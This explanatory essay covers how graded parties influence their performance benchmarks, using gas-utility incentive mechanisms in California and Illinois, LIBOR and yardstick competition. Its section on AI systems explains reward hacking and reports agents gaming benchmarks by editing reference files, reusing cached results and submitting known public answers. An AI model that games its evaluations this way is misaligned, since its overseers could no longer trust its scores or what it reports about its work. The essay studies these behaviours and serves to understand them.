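# How a Party Being Graded Can Move the Benchmark It Is Graded Against

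## What a performance reference is and how the graded party can move it

A performance reference is a figure or an answer used to judge how well a firm, a person or an AI system has done. For example, a regulator might let a company that buys fuel for its customers keep half of any saving relative to the average market price, and make it bear half of any excess. If the average is $100 a unit and the company pays $98, the company and its customers each get $1 of the $2 saving. The average market price is the reference, the company is the graded party, and the even split is the sharing rule. Some schemes call the reference a "benchmark", or a "baseline" if it comes from past figures.

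Regulators turned to such rules because utilities had little reason to bargain when they simply recovered what they had spent. Harunuzzaman, Costello and colleagues (1991) explain in *Incentive Regulation for Local Gas Distribution Companies Under Changing Industry Structure* that a gas utility knows far more than its US state regulator about what it could have paid, so even a close inspection of its contracts may miss waste. A market price gives the regulator something to compare the bill with, but the utility may have influenced that price, which would make the comparison less reliable.

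### Two ways to earn the same reward

Call the reference price R, the price the graded party actually pays C, and the share it keeps s. For each unit it buys, its reward is

s(R − C)

and if C is above R the reward turns into a penalty. With s at one half, cutting C by a dollar adds 50 cents a unit. Raising R by a dollar also adds 50 cents. The fuel company could get its price down to $97 while the average stays at $100, or go on paying $98 while the average rises to $101. Either way the measured saving is $3 and the company keeps $1.50.

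Its customers, who pay the purchase price plus the company's reward, were paying $99 a unit. They would pay $98.50 if the company bought more cheaply and $99.50 if the average rose, so the higher reference would cost them an extra 50 cents a unit with no benefit in return.

Moving R usually costs something too. A party that buys Q units gains s × Q × ΔR by raising R by ΔR, so doing this is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the cost, including any overpayment along the way and the risk of a fine. On a million units, a ten-cent rise in the average would bring our company $50,000. An exogenous reference is one that the graded party's actions cannot change, so ΔR is zero and the party can increase its reward only by lowering C.

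Sharing rules in use are often more complicated. Some pay nothing within a tolerance band around the reference, and others cap the payout. Harunuzzaman and colleagues call the tolerance band a "dead band" and justify it by the errors in estimating the reference. The share is also often well below half. Harunuzzaman and colleagues thought customers should take most of any gain or loss and found 80 or 90 percent reasonable. They cite New York, which let electric utilities keep 20 percent of the difference between projected and actual fuel and purchased-power costs. A smaller s weakens the incentive to save and the incentive to move the reference in the same proportion.

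### When the party's own price is in the average

An average market price normally includes the purchases of the party being graded. Suppose the buyer makes 30% of all purchases and pays 101, while everyone else pays 100. The average is 0.3 × 101 + 0.7 × 100 = 100.3. The buyer paid 1.0 more than the others, but its measured shortfall is only 0.7.

In general, call the buyer's share of the data its own weight, w, and the average price that everyone else pays M. Then R = wC + (1 − w)M, and so

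R − C = (1 − w)(M − C)

The measured gap is the true gap times 1 − w. The same factor reduces the credit for good performance. A buyer with a weight of 30% that receives half of its measured savings keeps 35 cents of each dollar it really saves, not 50. A sole buyer, with w = 1, always scores zero.

In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a reference without this flaw, in which the price a regulated monopoly receives depends on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. *Yardstick Competition* (2000), a study by CPB, the Dutch economic policy bureau, explains that the regulator compares each firm with a "shadow" firm built from the average of all the others. If four utilities have costs of 90, 100, 110 and 120, the most expensive one faces a shadow cost of 100 and a shortfall of 20. If its own cost were included, the average would be 105 and its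 shortfall would look like 15. Widening the group also reduces each firm's influence on the average, but it can make the comparison less fair. Harunuzzaman and colleagues point out that a small gas utility cannot get the quantity discounts open to large ones, so an average that includes large utilities would penalise it for its size.

On its own, the buyer's weight in the reference weakens the incentive to save but doesn't reverse it. If the buyer pays a dollar more on everything, R rises by w and C by a full dollar, so the buyer still loses. Overpaying is profitable only if some purchase counts for more in the reference than in the buyer's own costs.

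Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, worked out the general condition for financial benchmarks, where traders hold contracts whose payments depend on a published price. In their model a trader can push the price of one of its own trades away from fair value by some amount z. Let E be the trader's exposure, meaning the money it gains when the benchmark moves by one dollar. If the trade has size q and the benchmark gives it the weight f(q), the benchmark moves by f(q) × z and the trader gains E × f(q) × z. On the trade itself it loses γ × q × z, because it has bought too dear or sold too cheap; γ sets how much each unit of distortion costs. The z drops out, and the trader manipulates only if, for some size of trade,

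E × f(q) > γ × q

In a volume-weighted average, each trade counts in proportion to its size, so f(q) is roughly q divided by the total volume V. The condition then becomes E > γV. With γ at 1, distorting the price is profitable once the trader's exposure exceeds the total volume traded in the market behind the benchmark. Thin markets therefore make poor references. LIBOR, a daily estimate of the interest rate at which large banks could borrow from one another, was the benchmark for contracts worth about $200 trillion, while the volume of actual loans between banks was tiny by comparison.

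The same condition applies to the fuel buyer. Its exposure is s × Q, and since its customers bear the rest of any overpayment, overpaying by a dollar on q units costs it only s × q. The s cancels, so the buyer gains from overpaying when f(q) exceeds q/Q, that is, when the purchase has more weight in the reference than in the buyer's own total. Suppose the buyer gets 5% of its fuel at a small trading point from which a publisher compiles the market index, and its purchases there make up 40% of the index. Overpaying by a dollar at that point raises C by 5 cents and R by 40 cents, so the measured result improves by 35 cents on every unit the company buys, including units bought elsewhere. Duffie and Dworczak cite a press account of oil traders doing the reverse: they offered a small amount at a loss to push the published price down, then bought shiploads at the lower price.

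### Five routes to a better reference

Having one's own prices in the average is the simplest route, and the one that lends itself best to algebra. There are four others.

A party can shift the prices other people pay. If a large buyer bids hard for scarce supply, its competitors pay more, so the average price rises even if it excludes the buyer's own purchases. Shleifer's shadow firm is exogenous only if firms cannot affect each other's costs. Labour economists call this problem sabotage. *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1989) lists it among the drawbacks of paying people by comparison with their peers, along with colluding to shirk and applying for jobs where the co-workers are inept. There is some evidence that companies do it. *Costly Sabotage*, a European Corporate Governance Institute summary of research by Bloomfield, Bourveau, Lin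 and colleagues, reports that firms poach significantly more staff from the companies they are measured against, especially skilled people with long service. The poaching picks up immediately after a rival joins the comparison group, and the rival does not poach back, which counts against the explanation that the two firms had simply begun to compete for the same people.

The reference may also depend on quantities that the graded party chooses. Suppose a gas buyer has a contract at $4 a unit for delivery in any month, and its regulator values each delivery at that month's market price. Gas trades at $3 in summer and $5 in winter, and the customers burn it in winter regardless. If the buyer takes delivery in summer and stores the gas, it shows a loss of $1 a unit. If it takes the same gas in winter, it shows a gain of $1. The only difference for the customers is the cost of storage. The weights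 in a test can similarly depend on what the graded party does. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models AI companies' efforts to get a set of test tasks weighted toward what their own systems do well. In the model, the private return to that effort grows with the stakes attached to the score and with how open the design process is to influence. This result is a theorem about assumed functions and doesn't establish how much lobbying of this kind happens.

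A party graded against its own past can raise the reference before the comparison starts. Suppose a buyer's cost this year will be the reference for the next three years, and this year carries no reward. Wasting a dollar a unit now costs the buyer at most a dollar a unit, and less if it can pass the cost on to its customers. If it then stops the waste and keeps half of any savings against the reference, with steady volumes it gets back 50 cents a unit in each of the three years, or $1.50 in total.

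Finally, the party may produce the reference itself, or have the power to alter it. The most obvious way to set a target for a gas utility's costs is to ask the utility for a forecast, but Harunuzzaman and colleagues note that the utility then has an automatic bias to forecast too high. LIBOR was based on rates that a panel of banks reported each day, so a bank could move it by reporting a different number, without making a trade at a bad price. In one 2006 email that investigators uncovered, a trader in New York asked the colleague who submitted the bank's rates to set them as low as possible.

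### Influence without intent

Most of these routes can move the reference without anyone intending it. The buyer who paid 101 may have been trying to prop up the average, or a pipeline may have failed on a cold day. Either way, the average is 100.3 and the shortfall is 0.7. It makes sense to reserve the word "manipulation" for conduct that the party chose because it would move the reference, and to call the rest "influence". Duffie and Dworczak make a similar distinction in their model, between the trade a firm would make for its usual business and one it makes at a distorted price. The administrator who calculates the benchmark in their model sees only the price and size of each trade, not how much the trader stood to gain.

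Whether a buyer moves the benchmark on purpose matters a great deal for blame but not much for measurement. A fine may stop a buyer who schemes, but the factor of 1 − w remains even when buyers are honest, and it makes bad buyers look better than they are and good buyers look worse.

Influence can arise even when nobody is pursuing a reward. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) examined a reference built from two annotators' markings of text passages in six languages. Where the markings conflicted, the software broke the tie by position, which was a default setting rather than a documented decision. The finished reference therefore matched Annotator A more often than Annotator B in every language, by between 2.7 and 12.9 points. A system that draws boundaries the way Annotator A does will score higher on it, even though neither annotator was more correct.

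### AI systems as graded parties

Several of the cases below require some knowledge of how AI models are trained. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train one in stages. In a long first stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes a mistake. Later stages refine the model. In one of these, reinforcement learning (training by reward), a scoring procedure gives positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for others, and the adjustments make high-scoring outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score often comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known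 answer.

That known answer is a reference, and the model is the graded party. Training by reward depends only on the score, so it will reinforce outputs that score well by shifting the reference just as it reinforces correct solutions, even if the model has no plan or motive to shift it. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting how someone measures it instead of doing the task.

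An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory or a computer's command line, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Because an agent can open files, run programs and change things, it can move a reference in ways that a model answering exam questions cannot. For example, it can change a reference stored in a file that it is able to edit.

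The graded party can also spoil a measurement without breaking any rules. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, give the example of caching, where a program stores a result for later use. This is ordinary good engineering, but in a speed test, a program that reuses results from the warm-up run is no longer doing the work the test is supposed to time. In another task, the agent had to construct an efficient sorting procedure. It submitted an optimal design that was already public, with no sign of its own search, and received the full reward of 1.0. Shao and colleagues measure the damage as a gap, G, which is the score an agent obtained through a shortcut minus its score on the same task without one. In their paired comparisons, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. Calculating G requires a run with the shortcut closed off or some other defensible estimate of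 honest performance. Without one, an auditor can show that an agent took a shortcut but not how much the shortcut added to the score.

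## A California gas utility graded against market prices it could affect

Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas) is a real-world version of the fuel buyer in the examples above. Since April 1994, it has kept part of the savings, measured against published market prices, on the gas it buys for its "core" customers, the households and small businesses that have no practical alternative to gas. Large "noncore" users, such as power stations, buy their own. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the company, calls the scheme the Gas Cost Incentive Mechanism.

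The CPUC adopted it, and later a different version for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) in the north of the state, to replace after-the-fact reviews, which could be very slow. According to CPUC staff in *High Natural Gas Prices in Winter 2022-23* (2025), one review of PG&E's Canadian gas purchases took 54 days of hearings, and the CPUC ultimately disallowed $90 million of costs.

### How SoCalGas's benchmark works

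The benchmark combines published prices with the quantities SoCalGas itself bought. Trade journals survey deals at each trading location and publish an index price near the start of the month. SoCalGas buys most of its gas in the producing basins of the US Southwest, the Rocky Mountains and Canada. It buys the rest at the California border or at the "citygate", where its main pipelines meet its local network.

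For each location, SoCalGas multiplies the amount of gas it bought there during the month, minus any it sold there, by the index, which is usually an average from two journals. The benchmark for the gas itself is the sum of these amounts across all locations and the twelve months from April to March. SoCalGas' *Gas Cost Incentive Mechanism* (2010), the tariff that sets out these rules, includes the cost of pipeline transport in both the benchmark and the actual cost, so transport cancels out.

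The actual cost is what SoCalGas spent on gas, minus what it received for gas it sold. The company also deducts the fees it earns from "parks", where another firm keeps gas in storage space that core customers pay for, and from "loans", where another firm takes core gas and returns it later. The actual cost also includes some of the company's gains and losses on hedges (contracts that fix or limit a future price).

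For one location in one month, let I be the index price. SoCalGas buys a quantity B at an average price P and sells a quantity S at an average price X. Leaving out fees and hedges, the measured saving is

B(I − P) + S(X − I)

SoCalGas gains by buying below the index and selling above it. If it buys at exactly the index price, it scores zero, whether the index is $4 or $15. The benchmark therefore measures how well SoCalGas bought in a particular place and month, but not whether it should have bought in that place or month.

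Suppose the index is $4 in June and $15 in December. SoCalGas buys a unit of gas in June for $4, but instead of storing it for the winter, it sells the unit for $5 and buys a replacement in December for $15. The mechanism records a saving of $1 in June and nothing in December. The customers have received $5 and paid $15, so they are $10 worse off than if SoCalGas had stored the gas, and the shareholders may be entitled to part of the $1. The CPUC's staff evaluated the mechanism in January 2001, and their recommendations included new incentives to buy from the cheapest basin and to make better use of storage (CPUC 2002). Nicor, the Illinois utility in the next section, also had a benchmark that depended on its storage decisions.

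In the formula, if I rises by a dollar and nothing else changes, the measured saving rises by B − S, the net quantity SoCalGas bought at that location. SoCalGas therefore benefits from a higher index where it is a net buyer and is hurt by one where it is a net seller.

### PG&E's benchmark uses quantities set in advance

PG&E's Core Procurement Incentive Mechanism uses the same kind of index but does not depend on where PG&E actually buys. For each day, PG&E starts from an estimate of how much gas its core customers will need and fills that need from a prescribed list of purchases. The first four blocks are 75,000 dekatherms a day each from the Rocky Mountains, Alberta, the San Juan basin in the Southwest, and Malin on the Oregon border. (A dekatherm is about 1,000 cubic feet of gas.) Up to six more blocks come from the producing basins, cheapest first according to the indices of the previous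 two months. Border purchases come next and citygate purchases last. PG&E multiplies each block by the index for the current month or day and adds up the results.

PG&E is free to buy elsewhere, but doing so changes its actual cost without changing the benchmark, so a poor choice of location shows up as a loss. For the June sale in the example above, PG&E would record a loss of $10 as long as the storage plan behind the benchmark stayed the same, while SoCalGas would record a gain of $1.

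PG&E has some control over these quantities. Another of its departments supplies the daily demand estimate, and the list includes basin purchases only up to the pipeline capacity that the purchasing department holds. PG&E's trades can also affect the indices, as SoCalGas's can.

A prescribed list can also produce gains and losses that have little to do with skill. The CPUC's *Decision Regarding the Causes and Contributors to the 2022-2023 Gas Price Spike* (2026) describes a month when the list contained no purchases at the citygate. PG&E sold a significant amount of gas there, and the mechanism recorded substantial savings.

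### The winter of 2000–01

In its early years, the SoCalGas mechanism involved fairly small sums. SoCalGas kept half of any saving beyond the first 0.5 per cent. In the year to March 2000, it saved $24.2 million and its shareholders received $9.7 million.

The following winter, gas prices at the California border soared. The CPUC's 2002 decision lists several causes. An explosion on the El Paso pipeline in August 2000 and other losses of capacity cut deliveries to Southern California by 20 billion cubic feet (Bcf). Cold weather added 38 Bcf to heating demand. Low rainfall had reduced hydroelectric output, so power stations burned more gas than usual, an increase the CPUC's Office of Ratepayer Advocates put at 100 Bcf. The CPUC had also told federal regulators that a marketing affiliate of El Paso was withholding capacity on the pipeline.

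SoCalGas's trading added to the demand for gas that winter, and how much this mattered was long disputed. From June 2000 its purchasing department made "hub loans", lending core gas to other companies that would return it in the winter. The borrowers would then need gas when everyone else did, and SoCalGas would have less in storage. The most detailed account is *Interim Opinion on Phase 1.A Issues* (TerKeurst, 2004), a CPUC administrative law judge's draft decision, which the commissioners later rejected. According to the judge, the scheduled winter repayments were larger than ever before. In December 2000 the net repayments and SoCalGas's own border purchases came to 30% of what core customers burned and over 11% of all the gas that passed through its system. SoCalGas also sold gas during the price spikes.

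For the year to March 2001, Year 7 of the mechanism, SoCalGas reported buying gas for $223.6 million less than the benchmark. After the first half per cent, $212.2 million remained to be shared. Shareholders were due half of that, $106.1 million, which was about eleven times the previous year's award. Winter hedging had reduced costs by about $70 million, and short-term trades, including sales at the border, by about $134 million.

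Customers also did well, at least compared with their neighbours. A SoCalGas director testified that from November 2000 to March 2001 its customers paid an average of 65 cents a therm for gas, against $1.02 at PG&E and $1.07 at San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), a sister company of SoCalGas.

SoCalGas did not collect the $106.1 million. In July 2001 it filed a settlement with the Office of Ratepayer Advocates and The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group. The settlement cut the shareholders' portion of future savings, capped each year's award at 1.5% of the actual cost of gas, and applied both changes to Year 7 as well. The award fell to $30.8 million. Most of the reduction came from the new shares, which alone would have lowered the award to about $34 million, and the cap removed another $3 million. This estimate uses a commodity benchmark of about $2.28 billion, which the reported figures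 imply. SoCalGas said it conceded this to avoid a protracted regulatory battle that might put the whole mechanism at risk. A witness for the Office of Ratepayer Advocates said the office would in all likelihood have opposed an award of $106 million.

Southern California Edison, an electric utility and large noncore gas user, opposed the settlement, as did a group of power generators. Edison had paid the high border prices, so it had money at stake. Its economist, Paul Carpenter, testified that the mechanism gave SoCalGas "perverse incentives" because the company controlled storage and local pipelines and also bought gas for the core. On cross-examination, SoCalGas's head of gas purchasing acknowledged that only SoCalGas knew the total of its loans and repayments, and that his staff earned bonuses based on the department's overall savings. He said the loans were too small for the company to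 manipulate the market with them.

SoCalGas also answered that its trades made up at most 3% to 4% of the volume behind the benchmark indices. With so small a share, its own prices could hardly have distorted the indices as a whole, although its share may have been higher at some locations. The figure is weaker evidence on whether SoCalGas changed the prices that others paid. A company that lends out its stored gas can push up the border price without making any trade that a journal records, because the borrowers have to buy gas to repay the loan.

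In June 2002 the CPUC sided with SoCalGas, approving the settlement with a tighter storage requirement and calling Edison's objections "speculative at best". It agreed with the Office of Ratepayer Advocates that the 9.2 Bcf of loan repayments were small compared with 100 Bcf of extra demand from generators. That comparison shows that the loans did not cause the crisis, but it is weaker evidence that they had no effect on prices, because a little extra demand can raise prices a lot in a very tight market. The CPUC also told its staff to prepare an investigation into the price spikes, which it opened in November 2002.

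### The draft that found manipulation and the vote to reject it

In November 2004 TerKeurst issued the draft decision, finding that SoCalGas had manipulated the market and proposing that it refund $28.8 million plus interest. Only the commissioners can decide a case, and on 16 December 2004 they voted to reject the draft. A majority agreed that the evidence did not support its conclusions.

The judge had no complaint about SoCalGas's conduct up to May 2000. The company had bought and stored extra gas that spring and sold some of it at a profit, which benefited both customers and shareholders. From June, in the judge's view, SoCalGas lent and sold gas at the expense of filling storage for the winter. It then had to buy more expensive gas to replace what it had lent or sold. As in the June and December example, this hurt customers but not shareholders, because the benchmark rose with the price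 of the replacement gas.

The judge also concluded that SoCalGas had known its actions would push up border prices. SoCalGas acknowledged that its low storage had raised prices but said it had no reason to expect this, because in the summer of 2000 gas for winter delivery was trading below the current price. The judge was not persuaded and cited some of SoCalGas's border hedges as evidence that it had positioned itself to profit from a tight winter. However, the judge lacked convincing evidence that SoCalGas had set out to raise prices and allowed that it might simply have accepted higher prices as a side effect. The judge's draft found manipulation because SoCalGas had knowingly held back supply and then sold gas into the resulting price spikes.

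The majority of commissioners, however, agreed that SoCalGas's actions had brought its customers substantial benefits, according to *CPUC Ruling On Market Activities During California Energy Crisis* (2004), a statement by SoCalGas's parent company, Sempra. SoCalGas had submitted more than 700 pages of testimony from its officials and outside experts, who attributed the high prices to unexpected shocks. They estimated that demand rose by 322.7 Bcf over the period and supply fell by 106.4 Bcf. SoCalGas also pointed to its record of uninterrupted service and to gas costs well below those of other utilities.

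The low price that customers paid is good evidence that SoCalGas served them better than PG&E served its own. It doesn't show what they would have paid if SoCalGas had stored more gas and lent less, which is the comparison the judge was trying to make. The judge couldn't calculate that difference either; the draft says the effect of each individual supply or demand factor on prices could not be quantified. The refund was just the shareholders' profit under the mechanism from June 2000 to March 2001.

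The recorded amount of gas in storage depended on the counting method. In 2002 the CPUC found that SoCalGas had met its target for 1 November 2000, with 68.6 Bcf. Under that target, SoCalGas could count gas that borrowers were due to return by the end of December, so lending out gas for a few months did not reduce the recorded stock. The judge counted only the core gas in the company's four operating storage fields, which came to 53.1 Bcf, 11.9 Bcf below the bottom of the target range.

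The commissioners sent the draft back for rewriting, but the main parties soon began negotiating. In January 2006 Sempra and its utilities settled a class action in which the plaintiffs accused them of conspiring to restrict gas supplies and claimed $23 billion in damages. In May they settled with Edison. That August, in *Application of Southern California Gas Company* (2006), SoCalGas, SDG&E and Edison asked the CPUC to close the investigation and stop holding past awards subject to refund. These included $17.4 million for Year 8, which the CPUC had approved subject to the investigation's findings. SoCalGas and SDG&E maintained that they had not violated the letter or the spirit of any law.

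The CPUC's *Opinion Regarding Proposed Changes to Natural Gas Operations and Service Offerings* (2007) records that the Edison settlement was meant to resolve all issues between Edison and the Sempra companies in the investigation, and that Edison would withdraw its claims. Sempra also reached an agreement with state regulators and the California Attorney General in a separate case about gas service interruptions. One condition was that the CPUC close the border price investigation within 90 days, which would let SoCalGas and SDG&E keep their awards.

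### Should the benchmark follow the utility's purchases?

The parties to the investigation also disagreed about how to design the benchmark. Edison and PG&E wanted one that SoCalGas could not influence. The Office of Ratepayer Advocates thought it more important that the benchmark adapt to outside conditions. SoCalGas replied that it could have raised its benchmark only by moving prices in the producing basins.

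SoCalGas's reply is consistent with the formula above. A higher index adds to the measured saving only in proportion to the net quantity bought at that location, and SoCalGas bought most of its gas in the basins. Suppose it buys 90 units in the basins and a net 10 at the border. A $1 rise in the basin index adds $90 to the benchmark, while the same rise at the border adds $10. If SoCalGas also pays $1 more per unit for its border gas, its costs rise by the same $10 and the measured saving doesn't change.

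But SoCalGas could profit from a border price spike without raising its benchmark. It also sold gas, and sales at prices above the monthly index count as savings. These savings, S(X − I), grow when the price rises after the journals have fixed the index for the month. This way of profiting is closer to what the judge described, and it doesn't depend on basin prices. A benchmark that SoCalGas could not affect would still have let it profit on the sales, but would have charged it for the expensive gas it bought to replace what it sold.

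The Office of Ratepayer Advocates had a good reason to worry about fixed quantities. When a pipeline ruptures, a utility may have to stop buying in one basin and pay much more at the border. A benchmark still based on the cheaper basin gas would penalise the utility for an accident, while one based on border purchases would reward a utility lucky enough to avoid them. PG&E's list partly addresses this by including the San Juan block only in months when pipeline capacity from the Southwest is available. Each such exception makes the benchmark fairer, but someone has to decide when it applies.

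TerKeurst sided with Edison and PG&E in a draft that set the goal of a "more exogenous benchmark" for SoCalGas and left the details to a later phase. TerKeurst also noted that changes to the pipeline system since 2000 had removed some of the original reasons for treating the two utilities differently. The commissioners rejected the draft, and SoCalGas's tariff still weights the index prices by the gas the company actually bought.

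From Year 9, the 2002 settlement required SoCalGas to meet its storage targets with physical gas, so it could no longer count gas it had lent out. The tariff now sets a target of about 80 Bcf on 1 November and explicitly excludes loans. After the 2007 decision, the department that operates the pipeline system took over the hub from the purchasing department. The purchasing department still lends core gas and sells storage space under the name Secondary Market Services, and the net revenue still counts towards its savings.

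### The current rules and the Year 31 award

Shareholders now receive nothing on the first 1% of savings below the commodity benchmark, 25% of savings between 1% and 5%, and 10% of savings above 5%. If costs exceed the benchmark by more than 2%, shareholders bear half of the excess above that level. The annual award can't exceed 1.5% of the actual cost of the gas.

The CPUC's *Decision Approving Southern California Gas Company's Shareholder Reward for Year 31 (2024–2025)* (March 2026) approved an award of $8.37 million on savings of $42.1 million, measured against a commodity benchmark of $832.0 million. The CPUC's Public Advocates Office, which took over the work of the Office of Ratepayer Advocates, had checked the figures and proposed no changes.

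Buying gas below the index or selling it above accounted for $29.4 million of the $42.1 million. Secondary Market Services brought in $20.1 million, and parks and loans outside SoCalGas's system another $0.8 million, while hedging cost $8.2 million more than its benchmark. Customers benefit from the rental income, but it is not evidence that SoCalGas got a good price for its gas. Catherine Yap, a consultant for the power generators, had made a similar complaint at the 2001 hearings. She wanted the mechanism to encourage SoCalGas to buy gas at or below market prices, not to rely on hub services and financial trades. The CPUC replied that these services were essential tools for using assets that customers already paid for.

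Now suppose that the commodity benchmark had been $10 million higher and SoCalGas's costs exactly the same. The measured saving would have risen to $52.1 million:

| Saving below the benchmark | Shareholders' share | Year 31 saving | Year 31 award | Saving with a benchmark $10m higher | Award with a benchmark $10m higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 1% | 0% | $8.32m | $0 | $8.42m | $0 |
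| 1% to 5% | 25% | $33.28m | $8.32m | $33.68m | $8.42m |
| Above 5% | 10% | $0.54m | $0.05m | $10.04m | $1.00m |
| Total | | $42.14m | $8.37m | $52.14m | $9.42m |

The award rises by $1.05 million, and customers pay it through their gas rates. The increase is slightly more than 10% of the $10 million because the tiers are percentages of the benchmark, so a higher benchmark also widens the 25% tier.

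Under the 2000–01 sharing rule, the Year 31 award would have been about $19 million, and raising the benchmark by $10 million would have added just under $5 million (half of $9.95 million). In a year like Year 31, the current tiers therefore cut the reward for a higher benchmark by almost four-fifths, and the reward for a real saving by a similar proportion.

The $1.05 million figure also depends on SoCalGas having already passed the 5% mark, which it did by only half a million dollars. If its savings had been $30 million, the same change in the benchmark would have been worth about $2.5 million, because all of it would have fallen in the 25% tier. Under these rules, a higher benchmark is worth most to the utility when its costs are far enough above the benchmark to incur a penalty. In that case, the change would have reduced the penalty by $5.1 million. The 2002 settlement left the penalty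 rules unchanged, on the grounds that SoCalGas had exceeded its benchmark only once in seven years, and modestly.

The cap on the award had no effect in Year 31. It was 1.5% of actual commodity costs, or about $11.8 million, and the benchmark would have had to be about $33 million higher for the award to reach it. Raising the benchmark further would not have increased the award (a later section compares caps with other protections). Because the cap is a percentage of what SoCalGas actually pays, it is higher in years when gas is expensive.

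### The winter of 2022–23

California had another price spike in the winter of 2022–23. SoCalGas customers' January 2023 bills were on average 147% higher than a year earlier. The CPUC investigated and in February 2026 attributed the spike mainly to cold weather, pipeline constraints, reduced flows from producing regions and low storage. It did not find that SoCalGas or PG&E had improperly or intentionally contributed to the spike.

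In section 6.13 of that decision, the commissioners considered whether to change the two mechanisms and kept both. They agreed with their staff that the mechanisms still reduced the burden of regulation and aligned the interests of customers and shareholders. The CPUC's staff had calculated that SoCalGas beat its benchmark by an average of $114.6 million a year between 2015 and 2024, of which shareholders received $12.7 million. PG&E beat its own by an average of $47.9 million a year between 2013 and 2023, of which shareholders received $6.3 million. The staff took these results as a sign that the mechanisms worked. It is hard to know how much of the savings reflects skill, because both utilities earn money from storage and pipelines that customers pay for, which a typical buyer at the index price does not.

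Gas sales were important to both utilities' results. In December 2022 alone, SoCalGas's gas cost $111 million less than the benchmark, largely because it sold gas at the citygate for more than the benchmark price. PG&E recorded savings of $112.8 million in February 2021, when a winter storm disrupted supplies from Texas and it increased its sales. SoCalGas later voluntarily returned $37 million of its 2022–23 award to customers.

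The staff also suggested that the CPUC might consider how SoCalGas's purchases and sales affect the monthly indices behind its benchmark. In 2001, SoCalGas gave evidence that it accounted for at most 3% to 4% of the volume. That doesn't settle the question, because the figure covered all the indices together, and the staff found that trading at the Southern California border and citygate is now thinner than at PG&E's trading points. Timing also matters, because most monthly contracts are traded in "bidweek", a few days before the month begins. A purchase in bidweek for December can enter the December index, but a sale in the middle of December comes too late to affect it.

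The commissioners mentioned this suggestion but did not order it. The changes they did order were mainly about disclosure. SoCalGas and PG&E must now report their border and citygate trades separately and break down their benchmark costs and volumes by basin and monthly index. With those figures and the journals' data on total volumes, the CPUC could work out SoCalGas's weight at each location. PG&E must publish a description of its purchase list, which its tariff had left out, and must report by 30 April each year instead of taking 16 to 20 months, as it had been. It must also apply formally for any award, as SoCalGas already does, which gives the commissioners more room to find an award excessive after a price spike.

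The commissioners didn't change how hedges are treated, but they required SoCalGas to explain the treatment. Only a quarter of the gains and losses on winter hedges count towards SoCalGas's result, and the rest go straight to customers. In 2022–23 its physical hedges, which are fixed-price contracts for the delivery of gas, saved $10.1 million against the benchmark. The next year they cost about $210 million more than the benchmark, and SoCalGas still earned an award of $13.9 million. The staff questioned whether leaving out three-quarters of these results was in the public interest. The rule was made in 2010 out of concern that a utility facing the full loss might not hedge enough to protect its customers.

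The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had called the mechanisms "broken" and wanted shareholders to pay part of the fuel bill itself, perhaps 20%. A utility would then lose money whenever gas became more expensive, and there would be no benchmark for it to influence. The commissioners rejected the proposal, partly because they thought making shareholders pay so much of a cost set by the market would leave the utilities financially unstable.

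## An Illinois gas utility whose storage decisions changed its benchmark

Nicor Gas supplies about two million customers in northern Illinois, outside Chicago. From January 2000 to December 2002, it kept half of the savings when its gas cost less than a benchmark and bore half of the excess when it cost more. The benchmark fell when Nicor took gas out of storage, so its storage decisions affected the figure it had to beat, as SoCalGas's choice of where to buy gas did in California.

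The Illinois Commerce Commission (ICC), the state regulator, approved this Gas Cost Performance Program in November 1999. It replaced a rule under which Nicor passed the cost of gas to its customers without a markup. Storage is a large part of Nicor's business. According to its annual report for 2002 (*Form 10-K*), Nicor owned seven underground storage fields that could hold about 140 Bcf and rented space for another 40 Bcf.

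### The storage credit

The benchmark started from the market index price of gas at the time customers used it. That price alone would have set the benchmark too high, because Nicor bought part of its winter gas in the summer, when gas is usually cheaper. The ICC therefore deducted a storage credit for the seasonal price difference. It based the credit's withdrawal percentages on Nicor's withdrawals in 1994–98. The Illinois Appellate Court explained in *Citizens Utility Board v. Illinois Commerce Comm'n* (2015) that Nicor could raise the benchmark by withdrawing less gas than it had in those years and lower it by withdrawing more.

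Suppose customers use 100 units in winter, the index price is $5 a unit, and the credit is $2 for each unit withdrawn from storage. If Nicor withdraws 40 units, the benchmark is $500 minus $80, or $420. If it withdraws only 30, the benchmark is $440, but Nicor has to buy ten more units at $5 each. If the stored gas cost $3 a unit, this adds $20 to Nicor's costs, so the measured saving stays the same.

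So withdrawing less pays only when the credit is larger than the saving that storage really provides. Call the credit k, and let d be the extra cost of buying a unit now instead of taking one from storage. Each unit left in storage raises the benchmark by k and Nicor's costs by d. With an even split, Nicor's reward changes by

½(k − d)

Customers pay Nicor's costs plus its reward, so their bill changes by

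½(k + d)

A decision to withdraw less can therefore cost customers a lot while gaining Nicor nothing.

The ICC had to review the program after two years, and it finished hearing evidence on 10 June 2002. Soon afterwards, an anonymous whistleblower sent a fax to the Citizens Utility Board (CUB), a consumer group, alleging that Nicor was manipulating the program. All the parties agreed to reopen the case, which led to two disputes. One was about a stock of very cheap old gas on Nicor's books, which reduced its recorded costs. The other was about how little gas Nicor withdrew from storage in 2001, which affected the benchmark.

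### Cheap gas from the 1950s and 1960s

Nicor used last-in, first-out (LIFO) accounting, which assumes that a company sells its most recent purchases first, regardless of which gas physically leaves the ground. If the stock grows over a year, the company adds a layer to its books at that year's prices. If the stock shrinks, it removes the newest layers first. For example, a company might start the year with seven units bought for 30 cents each in 1960 and three bought for $3 each in 1996. If it ends the year with eight units, it records the sale of two $3 units. If it ends with five, it records the sale of all three $3 units and two of the 30-cent ones.

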